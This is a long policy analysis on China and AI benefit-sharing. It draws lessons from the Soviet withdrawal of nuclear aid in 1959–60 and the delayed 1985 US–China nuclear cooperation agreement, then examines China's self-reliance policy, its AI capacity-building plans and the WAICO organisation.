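In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. The Soviet Union then had to share responsibility for a confrontation with the United States that it had not chosen. During the fighting an American-made Sidewinder missile landed in China without exploding, and Moscow asked to examine it. The Chinese at first didn't answer, then said they could not give it up because they were studying it. This angered Khrushchev so much that he withdrew an offer of materials on a more advanced Soviet missile, the R-12. When the Chinese handed over the Sidewinder several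 months later, a crucial part of its guidance system was missing.

Soviet officials also began to stall on delivering the teaching model of the bomb. They asked China to build a special storeroom for it, then complained that the storeroom was not secure enough. According to one Russian account, the model and its documents sat in sealed railcars under constant guard for about half a year while officials waited for an order to send them.

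Moscow finally refused to give China a sample bomb or the design for one in a letter dated 20 June 1959, which a Soviet diplomat gave to Zhou six days later (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee*, 1959). The Soviet leaders said they were close to an agreement with the United States and Britain to ban nuclear tests, and that Western governments might "seriously wreck" that effort if they discovered Moscow was giving China a sample bomb. They added that China would need at least two more years to produce the material for a bomb, so the design could wait until the West's attitude was clear. Meanwhile, they said, Soviet experts would continue to help build China's nuclear industry.

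On paper this was a postponement, but the leaders also warned that once a test ban was in force, a Chinese test could give the West grounds to abandon the ban. China might therefore never have been free to test the weapon that Moscow had promised to help it build. The letter instead offered the protection of Soviet nuclear weapons. For China, that protection had the same weakness as API access to someone else's model, because the provider would keep control.

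In July 1959 Zhou Enlai passed on the party leadership's decision "to use our own hands and start from the very beginning", allowing eight years to build a bomb. China later named the bomb project 596, after the date of the Soviet letter, June 1959.

The rest of the aid continued at first. Khrushchev approved six more specialists for China's defence research institutes in September 1959, and Shen and Xia believe he initially meant the refusal as a warning. After a bitter quarrel between the two leaderships that October, Moscow slowed deliveries and forbade its experts to share key data. It recalled them in the summer of 1960. By 23 August all the Soviet experts in the nuclear industry had gone, taking important blueprints with them, although some left documents for their Chinese colleagues.

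The agreements had covered 30 nuclear industrial projects. Nine were complete by September 1960, and another nine had to shut down entirely for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. Designs for 14 of the 30 were still unfinished. Chinese engineers often had to start over because they had not yet mastered the key technology.

### Why did Moscow withdraw?

Moscow's official reason for withdrawing the aid was the test ban then being negotiated in Geneva. This was probably at least partly sincere, since news of the transfer could have damaged the talks. China linked the withdrawal to the test ban. In August 1963, ten days after Moscow signed a partial test ban with Washington and London, the Chinese government publicly accused Moscow of tearing up the 1957 accord.

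Shen and Xia put more weight on Khrushchev's political needs. He had helped China while fighting for his position at home, and by 1958 he was secure enough to do without Mao's support. The shelling of Jinmen then convinced him that Mao was too belligerent to handle nuclear weapons responsibly. The months of stalling before the letter support this view, since they suggest he already had doubts about the transfer itself.

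Other historians emphasise fear. Victor Gobarev argues that Khrushchev began as a romantic believer in world revolution but came to see that Mao might one day turn the bomb on the Soviet Union. Roland Timerbaev thinks Khrushchev feared being dragged into a war with the United States. Soviet officials had reason to worry by early 1955, when, according to another Wilson Center publication, a Chinese ambassador told one of them that China could withstand 100 million casualties in a nuclear attack. But Soviet officials compiled a list of such remarks after withdrawing the advisers, so it may partly reflect a wish to justify the decision.

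These explanations are compatible, and none requires China to have broken the terms of the accord. The Soviet Union abandoned its promise because its interests changed. It saw a possible deal with the United States, and it needed and trusted China less. An American promise to share AI would carry similar risks, even if the president who made it was sincere. Chinese officials would have to ask whether a later administration would still want what China was giving in return.

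### Did China build the bomb alone?

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over five years after the Soviet letter and well ahead of its eight-year schedule. It exploded a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. How much credit the Soviet Union deserves is still disputed, and both governments had reasons to exaggerate their own part.

The standard English-language history is *China Builds the Bomb*, by John Lewis and Xue Litai. According to Publishers Weekly's review, they found that Soviet help was critical early on but that the Chinese did most of the work without foreign assistance. Shen and Xia give the aid more weight, concluding that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six agreements and that no other country would have provided the same help.

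A paper from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) argues that the break with Moscow set China's nuclear programme on a successful course that it probably would not have taken if China had kept relying on Soviet help. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* goes further, arguing that foreign aid hindered the programme in the longer term and rejecting Soviet claims to have saved China at least 15 years.

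The Martin Center's argument conflicts with Shen and Xia less than it first appears to. Soviet training, reactors and designs could have saved China years of work before 1960, and continued dependence on Soviet experts could still have slowed it down afterwards, because Moscow had an interest in keeping China behind. But the aid is much less likely to have been a hindrance overall. By 1960 China had a research reactor, a trained workforce and nine finished industrial projects, and without Soviet help it would have had to develop all of these while also solving the problems that remained.

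The timing also weakened the threat of withdrawal. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the refusal to deliver the model a "blunder", because it came too late to stop the Chinese bomb and left Moscow without leverage. The Soviet Union could withdraw its experts and stop shipments, but Chinese physicists kept what they had learned. Anyone who uses technology as an inducement faces this problem, because the help that is most useful to a capable recipient often reduces its need for further help.

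China concluded that it should still accept foreign help but not depend on it. In November 1959, five months after the letter, Nie advised the leadership to "rely primarily on our own efforts" and to seek foreign aid as a secondary source. This was close to what China had been doing since 1955, when it began accepting almost everything Moscow offered while preparing to continue alone. That approach kept the damage from a broken promise survivable.

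### Self-reliance in chips and AI

The Chinese government remembers the weapons programme as "Two Bombs, One Satellite", after the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the satellite that China launched in 1970. Engelsberg Ideas' *How China learned to love the bomb* describes how the programme is still at the centre of China's nuclear commemorations, as a national, Party-led story of self-reliance. Chinese historians have also concentrated on what the country achieved after Moscow broke its promise. This official memory probably matters more for present policy than historians' views on the value of Soviet aid.

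Xi Jinping himself has used the programme as a model for technology policy. CGTN's *President Xi calls for efforts to win the 'three tough battles'* (2018) reported that he toured a semiconductor factory in Wuhan in April 2018. Axios' *China sounds alarm on tech self-reliance* and Sinocism's *Cast Aside Illusions And Rely On Ourselves* quote him as saying on that trip that in the past "we tightened our belts, gritted our teeth" and built the two bombs and a satellite. He said the next step in technology was to "cast aside illusions and rely on ourselves". In the Chinese text in Sinocism, he also credits the political system's ability to concentrate resources on big tasks.

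In these remarks Xi cited the bomb as proof that sacrifice and state mobilisation work, and did not mention the Soviet withdrawal. Comparisons between the chip controls and China's isolation in the 1960s come mostly from outside analysts. For example, Daum's *Standing on China's own*, a South Korean commentary from 2023, asks whether a secret "Two Bombs, One Satellite" project has begun again, after Huawei obtained advanced chips for a phone despite US sanctions. Inside China the comparison can be unflattering. Li Jie, a military expert in Beijing, complained in the South China Morning Post's *Back to the future of self-reliance for China's military technology* that today's Chinese "have lost the spirit" of the programme.

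China's doctrine of technological self-reliance is easy to trace without the Soviet analogy. In 2015, after visiting a research institute in Xi'an, Xi warned that a country cannot get core technology by begging for it (later reprinted by Huanqiu). That year China also launched Made in China 2025, which the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Defiant Chip Strategy* (2024) describes as a roadmap for technological self-reliance. Xi's 2018 speech to China's science academies, summarised in MERICS's *Xi speech reminds cadres that China is staying the course*, named chips among the country's serious bottlenecks. The American chip controls of October 2022 came later, so they cannot be the origin of the policy, though they made it much more urgent. In a June 2024 speech, *朝着建成科技强国的宏伟目标奋勇前进* (Xi 2025), Xi restated the goal of making China a leading power in science and technology by 2035.

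The clearest statement on AI came in April 2025, when the Politburo held its first study session on the subject since 2018. In the official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi told officials to "persist in being self-reliant". He called for a concentrated effort to master high-end chips and basic software, and for an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software. He also wanted China to "face disparities head-on", which suggests he did not think it had caught up. In the English version, Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), he urged using a new system for mobilising resources nationwide, which is close to the method he had praised in Wuhan.

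None of the specialists who commented on the session in DigiChina's *Forum* used the nuclear programme to explain it. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read the passage on chips as a direct response to US policy and to the danger of falling behind in AI, which Chinese leaders probably see as existential. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little the message had changed from earlier years. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, pointed out that the new national system leaves much of the work to the market, which makes it quite different from the secret state programme that built the bomb.

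The five-year plan for 2026–2030 continues the effort. Shortly before its adoption, Institut Montaigne's *China Trends 24* listed targets that included annual chip sales of more than 2.4 trillion yuan (about 288 billion euros) and production of 600 billion chips a year. It also listed full domestic capability below 22 nanometres and breakthroughs at 3 to 10 nanometres, where smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. These were expectations that China could miss, but they show where it is investing.

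Self-reliance is compatible with using foreign technology. DigiChina's editor explains the Chinese term for "autonomously" as "independent of problematic foreign dependencies or interference". China could meet that standard and still buy American chips, provided it could carry on if the supply stopped. It would fail the standard if it accepted an offer that required it to close its own chip or AI programmes, however generous the terms.

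## Did withholding nuclear trade from 1985 to 1998 win nonproliferation assurances from China?

In 1985, the United States agreed to sell China civil nuclear technology, but it withheld the sales for more than twelve years, largely because China was helping other countries develop nuclear weapons. By March 1998, when American companies could apply for export licences, China had joined the NPT, promised not to help nuclear plants outside international inspection, introduced nationwide export controls and agreed to phase out its nuclear cooperation with Iran. Withholding trade probably influenced the steps China took in 1997, but it explains much less of what China did before then.

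### What the agreement allowed, and what Congress added

An American company cannot sell a foreign country a nuclear power plant, its main components or its fuel unless the two governments have an agreement under Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015) explains that a "123 agreement" only makes trade possible, and each export still needs a licence or other authorisation. The recipient normally has to promise peaceful use and accept safeguards on what it imports. It also needs American consent before it transfers the technology to others or reprocesses used fuel to separate out plutonium.

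The Reagan administration began negotiating a nuclear cooperation agreement with China in 1981 and signed it on 23 July 1985. It was the first such agreement with a communist country, and some of its terms were unusually loose. Weeks's 1997 article *Sino-U.S. Nuclear Cooperation at a Crossroads* describes three disputed clauses. One replaced IAEA safeguards with exchanges of information and visits. Chinese officials had accepted safeguards in their agreements with Argentina, Brazil and Japan, but refused them here because they wanted equal treatment with the United States as a fellow nuclear-weapon state. Another obliged both governments to "favorably" consider requests to reprocess fuel.

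The remaining clause said neither side could use its domestic law as an excuse for not carrying out the treaty. China reportedly asked for this because the U.S. Congress had tightened export rules in 1978, which led to disputes with countries that already had agreements. Chinese officials were evidently worried that the United States, too, might change its terms.

Congress was more worried about China's own exports. Press reports in the early 1980s described Chinese sales of enriched uranium to South Africa and of heavy water, which some reactors need, to Argentina, as well as help for Pakistan with uranium enrichment and possibly with a bomb design. Shortly after the two governments initialled a draft in April 1984, American intelligence reported Chinese scientists at Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Chinese officials called Washington's request for new guarantees insulting. In June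 1985 an American ambassador showed Chinese officials a memorandum on what US law prohibited, which they endorsed verbally but did not sign.

*U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Kan and Holt, 2007), an earlier edition of the same congressional report, describes a House hearing that July at which two congressmen disagreed about whether any of this should stop the agreement. Stephen Solarz asked whether China could help other countries build weapons even without American technology. If it could, he saw little to lose by approving the agreement, which might draw China into the nonproliferation system. Edward Markey replied that the United States could hardly demand restraint from Pakistan, India or South Africa after making an exception for China.

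Solarz was right that an embargo could not stop China from exporting what it already knew. Nuclear trade could work only as an inducement, which required Washington to decide what China had to do to get it.

Congress approved the agreement in December 1985 but attached conditions. The agreement formally entered into force on 30 December, yet no exports could follow until a president certified three things:

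- The visits and exchanges of information were designed to be effective in ensuring peaceful use.
- China was not violating the American ban on nuclear trade with countries that help others acquire nuclear weapons.
- The promise to consider reprocessing requests favourably would not bind American decisions.

The president also had to report on China's nonproliferation record, and Congress then had 30 days of continuous session to review the matter. Ronald Reagan never made the certification. Bill Clinton's administration later told Congress that continuing contact between Chinese entities and people connected with Pakistan's weapons programme had caused the delay.

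After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, Congress added another barrier. A February 1990 law suspended nuclear cooperation with China until the president certified that China had given "clear and unequivocal assurances" that it was not helping, and would not help, any country without nuclear weapons to get them. The president also had to report either that China had made progress on political reform or that resuming cooperation was in the American national interest.

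### What China did

China took its first steps on nonproliferation before the agreement was signed in 1985. It joined the IAEA on 1 January 1984, and that month Premier Zhao Ziyang said on a visit to the United States that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. But Einhorn, then the State Department's senior nonproliferation official, testified in 1998 that China continued to help Pakistan's nuclear programme after signing the agreement (*Einhorn Statement on Nuclear Cooperation with China*).

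China joined the NPT on 9 March 1992 as a nuclear-weapon state, which committed it not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. Its nuclear deals in the preceding years had not been promising. In 1989 China announced it would sell Pakistan a power reactor, and in 1991 American intelligence discovered that it was supplying a research reactor to Algeria, which was then outside the treaty.

Negotiations over activating the 1985 agreement began in early 1995. American officials wanted China to stop helping Pakistan's weapons programme and the Pakistani plants that the IAEA did not inspect. They also wanted China to cut back nuclear cooperation with Iran, set up effective export controls and join other governments in controlling nuclear exports.

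In early 1996 the talks ran into a dispute over ring magnets, which are parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. News reports said that a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation had sold 5,000 of them to a Pakistani weapons laboratory. Washington froze new loans for exports to China from the US Export-Import Bank, a government lender. Einhorn says the freeze lasted three months, while Kan and Holt say it lasted one month from the end of February. Chinese leaders insisted that they had not known about the sale. On 10 May the State Department announced that it would not impose sanctions, citing a new Chinese promise not to assist unsafeguarded nuclear facilities anywhere. The department's *China's Record on Nuclear Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (1998) dates the promise to 11 May.

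That November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted by the Acronym Institute, said it was "high time" to put the 1985 agreement into practice. In May 1997 China's State Council, or cabinet, ordered government agencies and companies to control nuclear exports. In September it issued detailed regulations, with a control list that closely followed the one used by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries. On 16 October China joined the Zangger Committee, which agrees on the nuclear goods that NPT members should export only under safeguards. This was the first multilateral export control group of its kind that China had joined.

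The last assurance concerned Iran. Just before President Jiang Zemin's visit to Washington in late October, China promised Secretary of State Madeleine Albright in a confidential letter that it would start no new nuclear projects there. It suspended the sale of two power reactors and cancelled a plant for converting uranium into a form that Iran could enrich. It would finish a few existing projects, which the Americans considered harmless.

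Clinton announced at the summit on 29 October that he would activate the agreement. On 12 January 1998 he made the required certifications in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Clinton, 1998) and used the national-interest provision to get around the Tiananmen sanctions. He accepted visits and information exchanges as adequate, partly because American law did not require IAEA safeguards for a nuclear-weapon state. China therefore kept the exemption from safeguards it had insisted on in 1985. Many members of Congress remained sceptical, but Congress passed nothing to block the agreement before its review ended on 18 March.

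### How much did the withheld trade explain?

Nuclear trade probably had little to do with China joining the NPT in 1992, because two American laws then blocked the trade and serious talks about lifting the restrictions were still three years away. Weeks suggests that American diplomatic pressure produced some results that spring, when China also agreed to follow international guidelines on missile exports. President George H. W. Bush lifted missile sanctions in response to the missile agreement. China also had its own reasons to join the NPT. In *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, a doctoral thesis based partly on ten months of research in China, Medeiros (2002) notes that Beijing was rapidly joining international organisations and treaties, and that its leaders came to see nonproliferation as important to the country's image.

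The May 1996 pledge looks more like a response to punishment. China made it while Washington was withholding loans and considering sanctions over the ring magnets, and Washington dropped both measures afterward. Negotiators were also discussing the nuclear agreement at the time, so the prospect of trade may have helped, but the immediate penalties gave China a more pressing reason to promise restraint.

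The measures of 1997 fit the trade explanation much better. China was asking for the agreement, American officials had told it what the law required, and the new export rules, Zangger membership and Iran assurance all matched their demands. The Iran assurance is especially strong evidence because China gave up safeguarded civil nuclear business that the NPT allowed.

Even so, Beijing may have given the assurances as much for a successful state visit and better relations as for reactors. Jiang's trip was the first formal US–China summit in the United States for twelve years, and American officials had considered making the certification its centrepiece. Nobody can separate these motives cleanly, because the nuclear agreement would itself help make the visit a success.

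Comparing China's nuclear exports with its other exports helps a little in judging whether withholding nuclear trade worked. Sanctions, summits and China's wish for standing could have affected its missile and chemical sales too, but of China's exports, the 1985 and 1990 laws made only nuclear ones a condition of nuclear trade. Iran Watch's *Background Briefing on Nuclear Cooperation (Excerpts)* quotes a senior American official making that distinction in defence of the certification. He added that Washington had sanctioned seven Chinese entities in May 1997 for assisting Iran's chemical weapons programme. Einhorn admitted that progress outside the nuclear field had lagged and that China was still sending missile components and technology to Pakistan and Iran. Medeiros also finds that American policy had much more success with nuclear exports than with missiles.

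We would expect that difference if the withheld nuclear trade mattered, but there are other possible explanations. Medeiros thinks American incentives and penalties played a significant role, and he also stresses three factors inside China: how far it accepted a particular norm, whether its bureaucracy could enforce a commitment, and its wider foreign policy priorities. Any of these could have made nuclear restraint easier than missile restraint. China also made at least one concession outside the nuclear field. The Arms Control Association (1998) reported that China's defence minister promised on 20 January 1998 to end sales of anti-ship cruise missiles to Iran, although no law made the certification depend on this promise.

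### Why want American reactors when others were for sale?

China could build nuclear power stations without the United States. By early 1998 it had arranged to buy reactors from France, Russia and Canada. China could therefore get much of the value of this benefit without a deal (a high s in the earlier formula for a near-peer's decision), which should have made the inducement weak.

Einhorn said the Chinese thought highly of the safety, design and performance of American equipment. He may have been right, but he was defending the agreement, and Kan and Holt later judged that China would probably gain only modest technological benefits from choosing an American reactor over a French one. Access to American suppliers also meant one more serious bidder, so China could ask every bidder for a lower price or more technology. China may also have valued the agreement politically, since activating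 it would remove one of the sanctions left over from Tiananmen and show that Washington was willing to treat China as a partner.

Waiting for American nuclear trade had also done China little harm. In the 1980s, China planned for nuclear power to make up 5 percent of its generating capacity by 2000, but in 1999 reactors produced only about 1 percent of its electricity. It was postponing much of its nuclear programme for reasons that had little to do with American suppliers.

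Westinghouse and other American companies also wanted the trade, and lobbied Congress for the right to compete in a market worth as much as $50 billion. The Chinese spokesman who called for the agreement in 1996 added that the Chinese market was "very big", a reminder that American firms were also losing sales. Their interest made a deal easier to reach than one that gave a rival something for nothing, but it also weakened the threat to keep withholding trade. Einhorn warned Congress that China might leave American companies out of its plans if the delay continued, and that other suppliers would demand less on nonproliferation.

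### After the certification

Certification did not bring immediate large sales. The two governments still disagreed about how China should guarantee that it would not transfer American technology to third countries. The United States wanted a blanket assurance, while China offered assurances case by case. A memorandum from April 2000 reportedly said that the Department of Energy had held up 16 technology export applications since 1998. The governments agreed on a procedure in September 2003 through an exchange of diplomatic notes.

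Westinghouse bid for four Chinese reactors in February 2005, against the French company Areva and Russia's Atomstroyexport, and signed a contract in July 2007. Kan and Holt put the contract's estimated value at $8 billion. Chinese and foreign sources cited in their report said the deciding factor was how much technology Westinghouse would transfer.

The Congressional Research Service reports that by 2015 the first four reactors were under construction, China planned 32 more, and Chinese firms were taking over more of the work. They had also developed a larger version of the design, the CAP1400, which the contract allowed them to export. The report says few people thought China had a reactor that could compete in world markets without Westinghouse's technology. China used an American sale to reduce its later need for American suppliers, much as it had used Soviet help in the 1950s.

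China's record on the assurances was mixed. The Congressional Research Service found no sign of Chinese nuclear cooperation with Iran in public American intelligence reports covering 1997 to 2011. But Chinese companies continued to supply goods with both civil and military uses to countries such as Iran and North Korea, and the United States continued to sanction those companies.

By 2015, China had built two power reactors in Pakistan and agreed to build three more. All were to be under IAEA safeguards, so they did not break the May 1996 pledge. But China had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, and the group's rules bar nuclear sales to a country without nuclear-weapon status under the NPT unless all its nuclear facilities are under safeguards. Some of Pakistan's facilities are not. Other members had accepted the plants China was already building there, but the American government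 considered the new ones inconsistent with China's commitments.

Critics complained about this gap in January 1998, before the agreement took effect. According to the Arms Control Association, they objected that Clinton had not made China accept the suppliers' stricter standard. Gary Samore, the nonproliferation director on the National Security Council, rejected their claim that the administration had made a bad deal. The later reactor sales suggest that the critics had identified a real omission, even if China would have refused to go further.

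The original agreement was due to expire in December 2015. Barack Obama sent Congress a 30-year replacement that April, and the review period ended in July without a resolution to block it. The new agreement gave China advance consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel at safeguarded sites, subject to further arrangements, and added closer monitoring of materials and technology. Some Americans worried that the Chinese navy could use the sealed pumps in the Westinghouse design for its own reactors.

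In October 2018 the Department of Energy introduced a presumption against licensing newer reactor technology to China but left the agreement in place. It cited concern that China was diverting civil technology to military use. By then the restrictions probably gave Washington less leverage than it had in 1997, because China already had the Westinghouse design and was building up its own industry.

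### Did conditionality work?

Einhorn said in 1998 that Congress had created effective tools. On this view, if Reagan had begun the trade in 1985 on the basis of verbal assurances, American companies could have been selling reactors while China was still helping Pakistan's weapons programme. By waiting, the United States obtained published regulations, the cancellation of specific sales and a written promise on Iran, all of which it could check against China's later conduct.

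Einhorn also argued that the United States had to keep its side of the deal once China had met the conditions. Some members of Congress wanted to wait another year or add demands about missiles and chemicals. He replied that changing the terms would make China reluctant to accept American proposals in future. He was arguing partly as an advocate, but a distrustful recipient would care that the law set fairly specific conditions and that the president kept to them.

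A more sceptical interpretation is that China gave up little it still valued. By May 1996 Pakistan had received years of Chinese help, and it tested nuclear weapons two years later. China could promise to stop assisting unsafeguarded plants while continuing to sell Pakistan safeguarded reactors. It kept its missile trade largely outside the agreement and did not accept IAEA safeguards as a condition of buying American equipment.

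This interpretation fits Pakistan better than Iran. The cancelled conversion plant could have been an essential part of an Iranian weapons programme, and China seems to have kept up its restraint well after the United States had delivered its side of the deal. Export controls were also a burden, since officials had to police companies that had previously sold abroad with little supervision. Withholding trade seems to have won some useful changes that China might otherwise have made later or not at all, though by 1997 China probably had less to give up by making them.

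Assurances obtained through a bargain may weaken when the wider relationship does. According to Medeiros, many Chinese came to see some nonproliferation pledges as political commitments that depended on the overall relationship with Washington. When the United States pursued missile defences that China considered a threat to its security, China became less willing to support arms control.

### Why AI is a harder case

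In 1985 China had nuclear weapons but no working nuclear power station, so the United States could offer it civil reactors without adding much to its military power. Kan and Holt write that the Westinghouse sale would have no direct effect on the weapons programme, because China already had dedicated reactors for making weapons material and the American type was poorly suited to it. Civil and military uses of AI are harder to separate. A frontier model that helps a company write software can also help an army or an intelligence agency. China also already builds such models itself.

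The assurances concerned China's assistance to other countries. None of the American conditions limited the size of China's own arsenal, and China stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996 under a moratorium it had declared itself. A commitment to limit the training of powerful models, or to let foreign inspectors examine them, would restrict China's own AI programme and therefore be a much bigger concession than cancelling a contract with Iran.

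The United States could also wait because reactor designs stay useful for decades, and American companies still had something to sell after twelve years. An American AI model, however, could lose most of its value as an inducement within months if Chinese developers caught up with it.

The closest AI equivalent to the promises of 1997 would be a commitment about what China passes on to others, such as a promise to withhold models that could help terrorists make biological weapons. That would restrict China less than a limit on its own research. But enforcing it would require Chinese companies to change how they release their models, because a government that can stop a shipment of ring magnets to a particular laboratory cannot choose who downloads an open-weight model.

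## Does China see itself as a recipient of AI benefits or as a provider?

China already supplies AI technology to many other countries. Its government treats this as part of its foreign policy and has presented China as a provider in official texts since 2023. An offer that treated China as a country in need would contradict that position. China might prefer an invitation to supply poorer countries together with the United States, though Washington has strong reasons not to issue one.

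China also calls itself a developing country, but it uses that status mainly to speak for the Global South rather than to ask for help. In September 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced that China would no longer seek new special treatment in World Trade Organization negotiations, a material advantage of developing-country status. His government insisted that China was still a developing country.

### From equal rights to public goods

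China (2025) collected its main policy texts on AI in a submission to a United Nations panel on science and technology. In the earliest, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China calls on governments to share AI knowledge, release AI technology as open source and help developing countries catch up. China also says that suppliers should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries that receive their AI products.

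Other parts of the initiative are complaints. China argues that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text does not name the United States, but China published it a year after the first American chip controls.

China was asking other governments to stop blocking trade rather than asking for aid. A benefit-sharing offer makes access conditional on accepting a safety rule. If Chinese officials believe they always had a right to buy the chips, they will be reluctant to make a concession to get them.

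In 2024, China sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, meaning training, infrastructure and technology that help developing countries use and build AI. The Assembly adopted it by consensus on 1 July, with American support. The resolution is not binding, and governments can easily endorse helping poorer countries in general terms. But its adoption shows that China and the United States could publicly agree on the aim.

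In September 2024, China released the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. Its list of ten actions that China is willing to take contains no requests for assistance. The actions include building AI infrastructure and joint laboratories with other countries, and developing models for medicine, farming and poverty reduction. China would also help create training data in more languages and share its experience of testing and certifying AI. It promised ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025, after a first workshop in 2024.

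The plan does allow for rich partners, since China offers to work with all countries through "North-South", "South-South" and trilateral cooperation. In UN usage, trilateral (or triangular) cooperation usually means a developed country or an international organisation supporting a project between developing countries. For example, the United States could pay for a project in which Chinese engineers trained Kenyan officials.

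In its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, China described AI as a potential international public good, meaning something that benefits every country. It urged the leading AI countries to support the others with infrastructure, laboratories, shared platforms for safety testing, and training. China was by then doing or promising most of these things, so it evidently counted itself among the leaders.

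The 2025 plan also limits its call for open sharing to "non-sensitive" technical resources, which implies that a government may hold back sensitive ones. Chinese officials therefore accept in principle that a supplier should not hand over everything, although they have not said which resources they consider sensitive.

### WAICO

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aims are to promote international cooperation on AI and to guide the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

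*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists more specific functions. WAICO is supposed to support open-source AI, harmonise technical standards, make different countries' systems work together, and widen access to AI technologies and services.

The founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, together with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). No G7 or EU country signed, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* points out.

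Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists all eight). By November, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) put the number of founding members at 38. Of the known members, only China has companies that build frontier models, so it is bound to be the main provider.

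At the opening of Shanghai's annual AI conference on 17 July, Xi promised that China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years (Li, 2026, *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*). He said China would also set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese AI-based weather-warning system.

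Xi called WAICO a response to the Global South and said China was committed to providing "international public goods" in AI. According to the same official report, China is a "global leader in AI development" and its open-source models have more than 10 billion downloads. A government that describes itself this way to foreign leaders would find it awkward to accept an American aid package a few months later.

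In November 2026, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO. The invitation appeared in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, shortly before a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. According to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, which relays the South China Morning Post, Xie argued that the two countries could compete and still cooperate.

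Inviting the United States to join is much less than offering to share the leadership. The United States would enter an organisation that China had proposed and was hosting, after 38 other countries had agreed on its founding document. Many American proposals would likewise make China a latecomer to an arrangement that Washington and its allies had designed.

### How much has China delivered?

China has yet to deliver most of what it has announced. It made its five-year pledges in July, so they are unlikely to have produced much by December. China's legislature approved the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and members held their first meeting in Beijing that month.

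China has had longer to carry out the 2024 plan, but it is hard to find an independent account of how many of the ten training programmes took place or what participants learned. Fudan University's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time* (2026) reports that members of a Global AI Capacity Development Network met at the Shanghai conference, but a meeting of institutions is weak evidence that anyone has received useful technology.

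The training pledge is also small, at 1,000 places a year. If they all went to WAICO's other 37 founding members, each would get about 27 a year, but China has promised them to developing countries more broadly. That many places could help a small ministry with no AI specialists, but they will not create a national AI industry.

China's open-weight models have probably reached far more people than its official programmes. Companies released them for their own reasons, though the government now counts them as part of its contribution. Outsiders can at least check that anyone can download the models.

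Some members want more than training. At the Beijing meeting, an Iranian diplomat asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. China can easily supply models, but computing power is harder to provide because it requires large numbers of advanced chips, which Chinese companies also need at home.

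### Influence, markets and the Chinese reply

Critics see WAICO as a way for China to gain influence. The Business Times argues that the organisation can shape how the world uses AI without formal authority. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described the 2025 proposal as a test of whether Beijing could turn its economic power into lasting influence over the rules. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which relays the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes the launch as part of an effort to shape technology governance outside the UN system.

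China also has an openly commercial motive. The 2024 plan calls for closer cooperation on AI supply chains, and the 2025 plan recommends events that match AI companies with foreign customers. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) presents business deals and the founding of WAICO as results of the same conference. A ministry that learns to use Chinese models may well buy Chinese cloud services later.

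China replies that AI should be open to everyone and that other countries are the ones forming blocs. In his July speech, Xi criticised "overstretching the national security concept" and warned against a new historical injustice in AI. Chinese officials also say that WAICO supports the UN, and they can point to UN Secretary-General António Guterres's attendance at the signing. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres calls WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. But his approval does not make WAICO a UN body or give non-members any control over it.

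The charges of influence-building and market-building are fair, but they don't show that the aid is worthless. American aid has often served American interests too. Knowing China's motives is useful to a negotiator. If China wants customers and standing in the Global South, Beijing would lose a lot by accepting an offer that threatened either, but one that protected them might have some appeal.

### Pax Silica, the competing offer

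The United States has its own coalition, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. It covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes its purpose as building a group of trusted partners to compete with China.

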